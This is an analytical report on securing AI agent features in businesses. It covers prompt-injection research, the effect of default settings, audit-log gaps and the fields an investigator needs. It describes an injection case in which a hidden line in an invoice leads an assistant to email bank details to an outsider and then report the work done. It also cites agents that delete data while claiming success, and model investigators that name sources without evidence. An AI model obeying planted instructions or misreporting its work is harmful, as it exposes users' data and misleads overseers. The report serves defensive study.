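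Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried this kind of attack on recent models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They used 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts in each of 100 artificial scenarios. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the planted text must get the assistant to enter particular blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health tracker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 66 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10, and three open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, each resisted in one.

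The attacker's ability made a large difference. When weaker Gemini models wrote the attacks, Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. When Argon wrote the attacks itself, it did so in 87% of scenarios. A defence that works this year may therefore fail against attackers who use next year's models.

These results don't measure how often attacks would succeed against a product in normal use. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. They also chose harmless goals, partly because a model might refuse an obviously harmful action even after an injection has misled it. But a real attacker could also make many attempts, as the study did in each scenario. A criminal could open an account with the same assistant, test an invoice there until it works and send the company only the final version. The company's records would then contain none of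 the failed attempts that could have warned it.

### The odds over 1,000 attempts

Attacks with a low success rate can still succeed if an organization receives enough of them. If each attempt that reaches the model has a 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would produce three successes on average. If the attempts are also independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000, or about 95%. That chance passes 50% at 231 attempts.

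The independence assumption matters most for the second figure. Suppose all 1,000 attempts are copies of one email, which has a 0.3% chance of fooling every copy of the assistant and otherwise fools none. The expected number of successes is still three, but the chance of any success drops from 95% to 0.3%, and if the email works, it works 1,000 times. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, because attackers reuse texts and a company's employees often use the same model with the same safeguards.

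The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test, a single strong attack on the model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some targets evidently resisted repeated attempts, while others gave way early.

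The calculation also assumes that the rate stays at 0.3%. A vendor can lower it by training on new attacks, and an attacker can raise it by practicing. The figure is an average over one set of tests on one model, so it does not describe every organization. A successful attack can do less harm through an assistant that only summarizes public web pages than through one that can send email and change payment details.

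### Injections on public web pages

How soon an organization meets 1,000 attempts depends on how common planted instructions are. Google searched for them in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, and published the results in April 2026. It looked for typical phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and then had people check the results. Most of the phrase matches were harmless, such as articles that explained prompt injection.

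Many of the remaining instructions had aims other than theft. Some were meant to make AI systems change their tone as a joke, add context to a summary or recommend the author's business. Others were meant to keep AI systems away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number designed to steal data, including one that was plainly an author's experiment. It also found instructions to delete all the files on a user's computer but thought they were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

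Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google did not publish the number of malicious pages, so the increase could be small in absolute terms. Its search could also miss unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. The archive also excludes private emails and shared files, so it would not include the clerk's invoice, which arrived by email.

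In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages across 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly one page in 100,000. An agent that opened pages at random would rarely meet one of these pages, and many of those it met would be harmless. But an attacker who emails a company's accounts department doesn't depend on an agent happening to open the right page.

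About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. An employee investigating later would probably see nothing wrong on the page or in a screenshot of it, and would need the text that the model received. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 13 models and found that they followed the instructions in up to 8% of cases. The highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text, without the structure that identifies comments.

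That spring, the security company Forcepoint reported real-world prompt injections in the same week as Google's study, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

This evidence suggests that attempts are real and mostly crude. It reveals much less about successful thefts, because a scan of web pages can't identify the companies whose agents followed the instructions on them. A company without records of its agents' sessions might never connect a fraud to a web page or an invoice. Few thefts are known, which could be because thefts are rare, because victims have not recognized them, or both.

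### Prevention and records

If safeguards stop nearly every attack, a company might reasonably ask why it should pay to store and protect detailed records of its employees' work, since spending on prevention keeps the bank details from leaking and a log only helps explain a leak afterward. This argument has become stronger as models have improved. According to Anthropic's August figures, a customer using Opus 5 with all safeguards might never experience a successful injection.

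But those figures cover only the attacks Anthropic tested, and the Opus 4.5 results show that a stronger set can quickly change them. A defence against injection also won't stop an employee who deliberately asks the agent to send a file. The classifier may catch some of the model's own errors, because it compares actions with the user's request, but a company would still need to investigate the ones it misses.

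Records also help a company check for past attacks, as ShadowLeak illustrates. OpenAI confirmed its fix 11 weeks after Radware reported the flaw, which had existed for some time before the report. A company that read about the flaw in September would have wanted to know whether anyone had already used it against them, and could have found out only from records made before the announcement. Those records might also have shown that nothing had happened, which a company may need to establish before it decides whether to notify its own customers.

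Improving prevention also depends partly on records. Anthropic trains Claude on a library of attacks drawn partly from monitoring real use, and adds new attacks that succeed. If nobody records or recognizes an attack, the vendor can't add it to the library.

Logs do little to prevent the first theft, because an entry made when an email is sent does not bring the email back. Radware recommends recording every agent action partly as a deterrent, but an outsider who hides text in an invoice has little reason to fear the customer's log, though a dishonest employee has more.

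A record can still reduce the harm that follows. In the invoice case, weeks passed before the fraudster used the bank details. If the company had found the transfer on the first day, it could have warned its customers and their banks. It could also have searched for other sessions that had read the same invoice, which matters most when the same text can steer many copies of an assistant. Both steps require someone to examine the records in time.

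A company that can take only one measure should probably limit what the agent can reach, in line with Meta's Rule of Two. But most companies give agents access to private data because the work requires it, so they need a way to find out what the agent did with that data.

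## What switching a feature on by default changes

A default setting applies to every organization whose administrator never looks at it. Suppose 15% of administrators look at the setting for an agent feature, and a third of those want the feature. If it is off by default, 5% of organizations will have it. If it is on by default, the 85% whose administrators never looked will have it too, for a total of 90%. The difference between the two totals equals the share of administrators who never looked, however many of the others want the feature.

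This assumes that administrators who look make the same choice whichever setting they find. Experiments on defaults suggest that many people don't.

### Experiments on defaults

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants. Every study compared people who would get an option unless they refused it with people who had to ask for it. On average, participants took the option more often when it was the default, by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average gap was about 27 percentage points.

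The results of the 58 studies varied widely. Forty-six showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Almost all of this variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. One dataset supplied 41,952 of the participants.

People may stay with a default because they read it as a recommendation, because they think of it as what they already have, or because changing it takes effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects in studies where one of the first two reasons applied. An Owner who finds an agent feature switched on could easily take that as a recommendation, even if the vendor advises caution in a support article.

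Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this and found signs that studies with larger effects were missing. Correcting for the missing studies raised their estimate to 0.80. They advised caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and reduced the average to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43. They called the evidence for that group undecided.

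Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises the correction for assuming that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the published estimates were positive, a curve centred near zero implies that researchers left many negative results unpublished. But most nudges might do very little while a few do a lot, and the published data cannot show which explanation is right. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, considers both the original and the corrected average meaningless because the studies differ so much.

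Defaults probably change many people's choices, but the 27-point average may be too high, and it can't be used to predict what will happen with a particular setting. In the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*, the default made little or no difference when people had longer to decide. An administrator who spends an hour on one switch may resist the vendor's choice more easily than one who has to get through dozens of settings in the same time.

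Most of this dispute concerns people who are shown a choice. An administrator who never opens the settings page makes no choice, so the default takes effect even if its psychological effect is zero. For agent features, the number of administrators who open that page therefore matters more than the size of the psychological effect.

### Evidence on administrators

The evidence on IT administrators is thin. The best of it comes from Microsoft's account of its own customers and concerns multifactor authentication, a protective setting that requires a second proof of identity at sign-in. Microsoft reported that only 0.7% of monthly users of its business identity service had it in 2017. The company made it free on every plan in 2018, and a year later the figure was 1.8%.

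In 2019 Microsoft began switching it on by default for new tenants, its term for customer organizations' separate accounts, and more than 80% left it on. From 2022 Microsoft extended the default to existing tenants, often small ones that had never touched their security settings, and more than 94% kept it. In an earlier Microsoft count of more than 60,000 new tenants, only a few hundred had opted out, mostly to use the company's more flexible access rules.

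These figures suggest that the default had a far larger effect than the price cut. But the early figures count users and the later ones count organizations, so they can't be subtracted from each other. The data are also internal to Microsoft, with no comparison group, and the pandemic changed how people signed in during the same period.

The pattern might be different for an agent feature. An administrator has more reason to turn off a feature the vendor describes as risky than one it recommends for safety. On the other hand, employees annoyed by a new sign-in step complain to the administrator. A useful assistant may not draw complaints, so the administrator may never learn about it.

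Ruohonen's *SoK* (2024) reviewed 148 papers on secure defaults and found that most of their claims about human behaviour lacked robust evidence. One study reported that 83.2% of students had not changed their passwords, while another found that people frequently changed the default configuration of wireless networks.

Studies of technical systems show that default configurations spread. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (2021) examined the settings that protect connections to websites and found that when many sites shared a configuration, it was nearly always because a service provider had applied it to all of them. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of servers that connect AI models to tools, estimated that 6.8% could be used without authentication. Three recurring settings, which current templates make the easiest choice, made up most of the evidence for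 this exposure. Neither study asked operators whether they had considered an alternative.

In a study cited by *Automated Implementation of Windows-related Security-Configuration Guides* (2022), system operators named lack of knowledge as the main cause of security misconfigurations. The same paper warns that vendors have interests besides security and may be tempted to switch on settings that suit them, such as data collection. Vendors of agent features have a similar interest, since more people will use a feature that is already on.

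### How the default and the missing record combine

As an example with assumed numbers, a vendor offers 10,000 organizations an agent feature that its audit log does not cover. If the feature is off by default and 5% opt in, 500 organizations have it on without a vendor record. If it is on by default and 90% leave it on, 9,000 do.

Some organizations will have set up their own monitoring, such as a telemetry collector. An administrator who reviews new features is more likely to have done this than one who never opens the settings. Suppose 60% of organizations that chose the feature have their own monitoring, compared with 5% of those whose administrators never opened the settings.

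| Organizations with the feature | Off by default | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator looked and chose it | 500 | 500 |
| Administrator never looked | 0 | 8,500 |
| Total without a vendor record | 500 | 9,000 |
| Also without their own monitoring | 200 | 8,275 |

Switching the feature on by default multiplies the number of organizations without a vendor record by 18, and the number with no record of either kind by about 41. The second number grows more because the default mainly adds organizations unlikely to have prepared for the feature.

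Different assumptions give smaller gaps. If half of the administrators looked and a third of those wanted the feature, about 1,670 organizations would have it if it were off by default and 6,670 if it were on, four times as many. Not every organization with access would use the feature, either. If employees tried it in only a fifth of the organizations whose administrators never looked, and in all of the 500 that chose it, 2,200 of the 9,000 organizations with access would use it. Most of these would probably never suffer a successful attack. But in every version, the default adds only organizations whose administrators never looked.

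Microsoft's experience supports the assumption that preparation is uneven. Weinert, who then directed identity security at Microsoft, wrote in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* (2022) that many companies have no security experts and often no IT team, and that these companies are often the most vulnerable and have the most compromised accounts. Such companies are unlikely to set up a telemetry collector.

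An administrator has to turn on a feature that is off by default before anyone can use it, and can set up a record first. If the feature is on by default, employees may use it for months before the administrator hears of it. Enabling the Compliance API afterwards does not provide a record of those months, and Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* describes the same limit for Anthropic's developer service.

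The lack of audit logs may also make the administrator less likely to notice the feature. If agent sessions appeared in the log, somebody reviewing it for another reason might see them and ask who had approved the tool. Without those entries, the administrator might learn of the feature only from an employee, a vendor invoice or an incident.

### The case for shipping a feature switched on

Organizations that leave a risky feature on because they don't check their settings would also leave a useful one off. If Anthropic had released Cowork switched off, many small companies would have paid for a subscription that included it and never used it, because they had nobody to find the setting. Their employees might have spent hours on work that the agent could have done in minutes. A fair comparison of the two defaults has to include those losses, which fall mostly on the same organizations without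 an IT team.

Anthropic also disclosed the gap in its records, and a customer who read the warnings in its March support article could make an informed decision. But anyone who missed the warnings had Cowork switched on without having made that decision. If Cowork had been off by default, an Owner looking for the switch would have been more likely to see the warning before anyone used the agent.

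An Owner could also switch Cowork off easily, but had to know the feature existed. Switching it off would not have produced a record of earlier sessions.

Anthropic labelled Cowork a research preview, so customers had reason to expect missing functions. People often accept faults in unfinished software in return for trying it first. That is a good reason to let people opt in, but a weaker one for a vendor to enrol an entire organization, because the employee who sees the label is usually not the person responsible for the company's records. Cowork also still lacked audit logs after Anthropic dropped the label.

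Telemetry was available throughout, and it was useful to some customers. A large company with a security team could send Cowork's events to its SIEM and learn which tools the agent had used. The company might have been able to investigate the clerk's case reasonably well, especially if it had also kept the conversation history from the clerk's computer. But the telemetry needed a collector, so it was least useful to organizations that had not set one up.

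Wide use also reveals faults that testing misses. Ruohonen cites researchers who doubt that anyone can design in advance a secure default that anticipates every way people will use a system. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts will probably not appear in a small trial, but a vendor with thousands of customers might see it in the first week. Anthropic uses attacks found in real use to train later models, so customers who never try the agent may benefit too.

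But somebody has to notice the fault. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, the security executive Paul Cragg describes agents that do something unintended, such as deleting data, and then report that the task went well. A customer who sees only that message won't know there is a fault to report to the vendor. The vendor may detect some faults from its own systems, but it often can't tell whether a customer wanted a particular file sent. Records alone don't solve this. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs of its agents' break-ins this year and still did not catch them.

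A vendor might also argue that employees who cannot use an agent at work will turn to personal accounts, leaving the employer with no administrator controls, no telemetry and perhaps no contract covering its data. This is a real danger, and a business feature with an incomplete record may well be safer than a personal account with none. How often employees would turn to personal accounts is uncertain. This risk is also a reason to make an approved agent easy to obtain, which an administrator can do by turning the feature on for those who ask. A missing audit record also removes one of the main advantages of a business account over a personal one.

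All these replies are weaker for features that can do little harm. AWS's *AI and agent security in Amazon Quick*, a guide to Amazon's AI assistant for businesses, uses a simpler test than Meta's Rule of Two. Its two conditions are that the assistant can read untrusted content and that it can take a consequential action. A tool that summarizes public web pages and can't send or change anything meets only the first. If an administrator discovers such a tool three months late, the delay has probably done the company little harm, even without a transcript. The off switch is an adequate remedy in that case, and the benefit to small companies may justify the default. The clerk's assistant meets both conditions, so by the time an administrator discovers it, there could have been a theft that nobody can investigate.

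### The log that revealed the 2023 email intrusion

Governments had already learned what happens when a vendor gives only some of its customers an important record. In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that reviewed major cyber incidents. The Board reported that the hackers were believed to be linked to the Chinese state.

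The hackers had obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. With it they could make tokens that Exchange Online accepted, so they did not need anyone's password. They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion. Its security staff had written a detection rule, named Big Yellow Taxi, that examined MailItemsAccessed, a log that tracks access to individual mailboxes. On June 16 the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Over the next ten days, Microsoft confirmed the intrusion and identified the 21 other affected organizations.

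The department could read that log only because it had bought a costlier licence for government agencies, which included Microsoft's premium audit service. Customers without that service had no access to this kind of log. The Board criticized Microsoft for failing to detect the theft of its key and relying on a customer to report the anomalies. If the State Department had bought a cheaper licence, the hackers might have kept their access longer, though another victim or Microsoft could have found them eventually.

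The Board recommended that cloud providers adopt a minimum standard for audit logging, with logging switched on by default and included "without additional charge". Microsoft later widened customers' access to its logs. The Board also advised Microsoft to assess and address the security risks of new features before deploying them.

The Exchange case differs from the agent features in that the hackers were outsiders with a stolen key and no AI assistant was involved. Microsoft was also already selling the necessary log, whereas in March 2026 no Anthropic plan included an audit record of Cowork. Since August, Team customers have been in a position closer to the Exchange case, because Anthropic now produces the transcripts but offers them only to Enterprise customers.

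In both cases, one customer's record can also protect others. The State Department's log led Microsoft to 21 organizations that had not reported a problem. If one company found the planted line in an invoice and reported it, the vendor could look for the same text in other customers' sessions. Charging for logs or restricting them to certain plans reduces the number of customers who could make that first report.

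The episode also shows that a log alone is not enough. The State Department needed staff who could write a rule and were willing to follow up an ambiguous alert. A company without an IT team would not have done this even if Microsoft had given it the log for free. The log might still have helped such a company later, because an outside investigator could have used it to find out which emails the hackers had read.

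### CISA's guidance on defaults and logging

The Board's recommendation agreed with advice that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US civilian cyber defence agency, had already published with foreign partners. CISA's *Overview* defines products as secure by default if customers can use them safely "out of the box", with few or no changes to the settings and no extra charge for security features. CISA aims to move much of the work of staying secure from customers to manufacturers. It says the features included at no extra charge should include logging, multifactor authentication and single sign-on.

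In October 2023, CISA and its partners extended the guidance to makers of AI software and models (CISA, 2023). A plan that switches an agent on but omits the audit log falls short of that guidance because customers have to change a setting to avoid the risk and pay for a higher plan to get the log. Anthropic could reply that the agent has other safeguards on by default, including permission requests and automated checks, and that the guidance does not list every log a product must have.

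The guidance has never bound vendors. CISA's related *Secure by Design Pledge*, which software makers can sign, is also voluntary and not legally binding. CISA's announcement of the guidance's first version, *U.S. and International Partners Publish Secure-by-Design and -Default Principles and Approaches*, now carries a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy. That notice applies to the announcement and does not show that CISA has withdrawn the principles. CISA and the FBI updated related voluntary guidance for software makers in January 2025, and the Australian government's cyber security site still carried the joint guidance in June 2026.

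On August 20, 2026, CISA (2026) released a Logging Reference Architecture to help federal agencies record and monitor activity on their systems. It addresses agencies that run software, so it does not require vendors to include logs in their cheaper plans. A customer who wants that today would have to negotiate it or choose another product.

### Other ways to release a feature

Security engineers have recommended restrictive defaults for half a century. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed fail-safe defaults, under which a system denies access unless a specific condition permits it. Ruohonen describes a later extension, "off by default", which applies the same idea to whole functions. He notes that security features are an exception and should start switched on. A vendor following both principles would release an agent switched off with its audit log switched on, the opposite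 of Cowork's defaults in March.

Amazon Quick has an option close to this. An administrator can restrict a category of AI capabilities, and Amazon denies new capabilities in that category from launch until the administrator explicitly allows them. A standing rule like this could have protected Enterprise customers who wanted Claude's browsers off before Anthropic changed the default in September.

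But an administrator has to choose Amazon's rule, and it requires an Enterprise subscription. It therefore helps attentive organizations with larger budgets and leaves the others with whatever default Amazon sets. AWS also acknowledges that the product's chat logs contain what the user and the assistant wrote but omit the text of documents that the assistant retrieved. In the invoice case, the planted line could be missing from the log even though the administrator had approved the agent and recorded its conversations.

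A vendor can also switch a feature off just for organizations with special obligations. Anthropic does this for customers that have enabled its settings for US health-privacy law. The rule is easy to apply because those customers have already identified themselves. It protects a hospital that has enabled the settings, but it would not protect the clerk's company, which holds bank details and no medical records.

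Releasing an agent to a pilot group keeps more of the benefits of early use. OpenAI recommended this for Atlas, and Enterprise customers can now limit Cowork to selected groups. A company might give the agent to 20 volunteers for a month, record their sessions and check how it handles real invoices. If something goes wrong, the company has few sessions to examine and knows who took part.

A pilot is better at finding common faults than rare attacks. If the volunteers encounter 20 independent injections, each with a 0.3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 6%. A month without an incident would therefore be weak evidence about the risk to the whole company. The company could still learn from the pilot that the assistant often sends the wrong attachment, and that the log records enough to explain why. It could plant harmless test instructions in the volunteers'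 files instead of waiting for an attacker.

Microsoft's rollout of multifactor authentication shows how a vendor can change a default with more warning. Microsoft started with customers who seemed suited to the change and notified their administrators by email and in its message centre. The administrators then saw a prompt when they signed in, and could postpone it for up to 14 days or opt out. For a later set of access policies, Microsoft gave customers 90 days to review each policy before it took effect, and in that time logged what the policy would have done without enforcing it.

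A vendor cannot copy the last step exactly for an agent, because nobody can know what the agent would have done with a request that no employee made. The vendor could still notify administrators, turn on the audit log and wait 90 days before making the agent available. This would give a careful administrator time to refuse, and an organization that ignored every message would at least have a log from the first session. Customers would go without the agent's help for those three months, and the vendor would go without their usage, so the delay makes more sense for an agent that can send the company's files than for one that only summarizes public pages.

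## What the record must contain

Turning on a log before turning on the agent helps only if the log contains what an investigator needs to know. Audit logs for ordinary business software mostly record what people did, such as signing in, opening a file or changing a setting. When an agent acts under a user's name, the company also needs a record of the agent's steps and the text that led to them.

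### The investigator's questions

In the invoice case, the company would want to know:

- who made the request
- what the assistant read
- which tools it called, and with what arguments (the inputs to a tool, such as a file path or a recipient)
- whether a person or a rule approved each action
- what changed or left the company
- whose assistants read the same content

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, draw a similar list from traditional security auditing. They also ask whether a risk persists after the session ends. An agent with long-term memory might save the invoice's instruction as a user preference and act on it a week later. An investigator who looked only at the later session would find the harmful action but not the invoice that led to it.

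The questions determine which fields the record needs.

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Verified user | Whose account started the work |
| Agent identifier | Whether the agent or the person acted |
| Session identifier | Which entries belong to the same piece of work |
| Time | The order of events, and which entries in other systems match them |
| Model and settings version | What the agent was able and allowed to do at that moment |
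| Tool | The kind of action |
| Arguments | Which file, recipient or account number was involved |
| Result | Whether the action worked, and what text came back |
| Approval | Whether a person, a saved rule or a classifier allowed the action |
| Source of each input | Whether text came from the user, a file, a web page or memory |
| Link to the request | Which request set off the event |

The record of each input's source could include a fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical copies have the same code, so a company could search for it to find every session that read the same invoice, even if it had not stored the invoice's text. But changing one character produces a different code, so an attacker could evade the search by varying each copy.

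### Anthropic's three records, field by field

Anthropic's audit log export is the least informative about agents because none of its listed events describes a tool call. Its entries omit conversation titles, but Anthropic says it records the new name when someone renames a conversation.

The Compliance API's Activity Feed covers a broader range of events. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists 645 types, including views of chats and files, changes to the organization's settings, and access to customer data by an Anthropic employee. According to Datadog, which sells monitoring software, each entry includes the time and activity type, plus the actor's email and network address where applicable. The feed could help the clerk's company work out which settings applied on the day of the theft.

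Cowork's telemetry is the only one of the three main records with a documented field for approvals. It records each permission decision as an acceptance or a rejection, along with the decision's source. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the source codes separate a user's temporary approval from a permanent one, and both from a decision made by configuration. In automatic approval mode, the classifier's decisions also have the source "config", so an investigator has to check a second field to identify them. Anthropic added this field in a later version of the desktop app. It gives the verdict as allow, block, no usable verdict or unavailable, and Cowork refuses the action unless the verdict is allow.

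A company can use the content setting on each employee's device to add the text of prompts and responses to the record, along with tool details such as file paths, web addresses and commands. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, sessions that start on the web or in the phone app, and scheduled tasks that run in the cloud, send only metadata regardless of this setting. Tool details also include the service and tool names for tools that work through a connector. A metadata-only event might therefore show that the assistant used a connector but not that it sent an email.

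Even with every kind of content switched on, the telemetry could show that the assistant read a particular invoice and then emailed a particular address, but it is unlikely to contain the hidden line in the invoice that prompted the email. Anthropic's comparison of the records lists only metadata, such as size and success, for the results of Cowork's tools.

A transcript from the Compliance API can include that sentence, but by default Anthropic cuts off each tool input and each piece of returned text at 10,000 bytes, roughly 1,600 English words. An investigator can raise the limit to about one megabyte and should do so before concluding that a long document contained no instruction.

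The transcript's contents also depend on the file's format. In transcripts of local sessions, Anthropic replaces PDFs and images with a note that the content is not shown. Many invoices are PDFs. If the assistant's tool extracted the invoice's text before passing it to the model, the hidden line would be in the transcript. If the model received the PDF itself, the transcript would show only that it had received a document, and the company would need the original invoice from its mail system or shared folder.

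The transcript also labels some text as the user's although the user didn't type it. Project instruction files appear under the user role, and so does the text of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. Anthropic does not mark skill text to distinguish it from the user's messages. If an attacker altered one of these files, an investigator could mistake the planted instruction for the clerk's own request.

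| Field | Audit log export | Cowork telemetry | Compliance API transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified user | Actor, where available | Account and email address | Account, with the email address in the session list |
| Agent identifier | None listed | Product name | Product name; an agent code for some cloud sessions |
| Session identifier | A code for each chat | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Time of the entry | Time of each event, plus a sequence number | For local sessions, time of each call to the model |
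| Model and settings version | No | Model, app version and permission mode | Model, for local sessions |
| Tool | No | Yes, but connector names need content capture | Yes |
| Arguments | No | Truncated, and only with content capture | Yes, up to the size limit |
| Result | No | Success, duration and size | Text, up to the size limit |
| Approval | No | Decision and source | No |
| Source of each input | No | No | Partly, because each result is tied to a tool call |
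| Link to the request | No | A code shared by all events from one prompt | The order of the messages |

The telemetry and the transcript complement each other. Anthropic notes that customers can run the two in parallel but does not mention a session code that appears in both, so an investigator might have to match entries by user, time and tool name. That could be difficult if the clerk had several sessions open at once.

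### OpenAI's logs for workspace agents

OpenAI's compliance logs for workspace agents, which teams build and share within ChatGPT, record several things that Anthropic's transcripts do not. *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists events for when each run starts, completes or fails, the agent's messages, calls to connected services, the use of skills, and changes to the triggers that start an agent automatically. It also lists every read, write and deletion in the agent's memory. An investigator could use the memory events to find out when an agent saved a planted instruction and which later runs retrieved it.

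The Compliance API also gives customers each agent's full configuration and a log of every change to it. If someone widened an agent's permissions the day before a theft, the company could find out who made the change. For Cowork, an investigator would have to reconstruct the settings from the Activity Feed and the versions in the telemetry.

OpenAI's list does not include an event for approvals. By default, agents need human approval before they change anything in a connected service, though an agent's builder can alter this. The listed events would show an investigator that the agent had requested and completed a call, but not whether anyone had approved it. OpenAI also offers traces of each run, which may contain approvals, but the overview does not describe the traces' fields.

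Agents that run in Slack, a workplace messaging service, generally use a shared connection or one that their builder set up, because Slack cannot pause a run for each person to sign in. The connected service's log would then show the account used for that connection, regardless of who asked for the work. The company would need OpenAI's record to connect the action to a person.

OpenAI's logs differ in how much content they record. Elastic, which makes log-search software, describes a separate application log that includes the request sent to a connected service and any items returned. For workspace agents, OpenAI mentions only metadata about calls to connected services. It is unclear whether the application log covers calls made by workspace agents, so a customer that relies on these logs should run an agent on a test document and check what appears.

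### Reconstructing the invoice case

Suppose the clerk used Cowork on an office computer and the company kept both metadata-only telemetry and the transcript. The hidden line was in invoice 17, which the assistant read as text.

| Time | Event | Telemetry | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:31 | The clerk asks the assistant to work through the folder | A prompt and its length | The clerk's words |
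| 10:36 | The assistant reads invoice 17 | A tool succeeded, with the size of its result | The file path and the text, including the hidden line |
| 10:40 | It reads the customer bank details | A tool succeeded, with the size of its result | The file path and the text, up to the size limit |
| 10:42 | It emails the file to an outside address | An approval and its source, then a tool that succeeded | The recipient, message and attachment |
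| 10:47 | It fills in the spreadsheet | A tool succeeded | The figures it entered |
| 10:48 | It reports that the invoices are done | A response without its text | The assistant's words |

The audit log export might contain the clerk's sign-in that morning. None of its listed events corresponds to anything in the table.

The telemetry would show that one prompt led to two file reads and a successful connector call at 10:42, and whether the clerk had approved that call. If the company had captured tool details, it would also know which files the assistant opened and probably who received the email. It still would not know whether the clerk, the model or the invoice was responsible, because the telemetry contains neither the clerk's prompt nor the invoice's text. If the company had also captured the prompt, it could see that the clerk had never asked for the bank details, which would leave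 the model and something it had read as possible causes.

With the transcript, the company could see that the email matched the hidden line and not the clerk's request. It could not tell whether the clerk had approved the email, which matters if the clerk is accused of carelessness. The telemetry could show whether the clerk approved it, but not what the clerk saw on the screen. An approval request to "send an email" would produce the same entry as one to "send customer-bank-details.xlsx to an unknown address", so a better record would also store the text of the approval request.

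The times in the transcript are approximate. For local sessions, Anthropic gives every message it reconstructs from one call to the model the same timestamp. In Anthropic's example of the failing test, the user's request and the assistant's first tool call share a time, and the tool's result appears 27 seconds later, with the next call. The company would do better to use the telemetry, which has an event for each tool, to match the email to an entry in the mail system. The telemetry's sequence numbers start again if a session stops and resumes, so an investigator should sort by time first and use the numbers only for events that share a timestamp.

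It is harder to find out who made a request when nobody typed it. A scheduled Cowork task in the cloud belongs to an agent, and the session record includes the name of the person who started the run if Anthropic has recorded one. The record has no field for the task's name or schedule, so the company would have to recognize the task from the text of its prompt.

To find other employees whose assistants had read the invoice, the company could search their transcripts for the hidden line. Anthropic lets customers filter sessions by time but lists no filter for text, so the company would have to download every transcript from the period and search the copies. The search would miss any session in which the model received the invoice as a PDF. Searching the mail system for the same attachment would show who else had received it by email, but not which assistants had opened it.

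### Testing where a value came from

An investigator with a transcript can test where a particular value, such as a recipient's address, first appeared. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, set out a simple procedure. They choose an action and one value in its arguments, and then ask three questions:

1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which external records that the agent received before the action contain it?
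3. Which of those records did the agent cite as its basis for the action?

They write the answer to the second question as H(s, a), the set of earlier records that contain the value s before action a. The third answer is

J(s, a) = H(s, a) ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B_a}

Here B_a is the list of labels the agent cited, m is a table that connects each label to a stored record, and ∩ means that only records in both sets count. In one case, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it, citing "in-3". A search of the earlier records finds the number in the bill, but an investigator can establish that "in-3" refers to the bill only if somebody saved the table.

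Yun and colleagues tested the procedure on saved runs in which three small commercial models carried out tasks for a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a research environment for prompt injection. The researchers considered 96 runs by a fixed rule, without regard to whether an attack had succeeded, and found a suitable action and value in 64 of them, across 13 tasks. Two other language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators and answered the questions from different sets of evidence.

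Without the table of labels, Sonnet found every earlier record that contained the value in all 64 cases. In 28 cases, nobody could answer the third question without the table, and the correct response was to say so. Sonnet named a source without evidence in 26 of those cases, and 22 of these guesses matched the full record. Luna made 21 such guesses, of which 12 matched.

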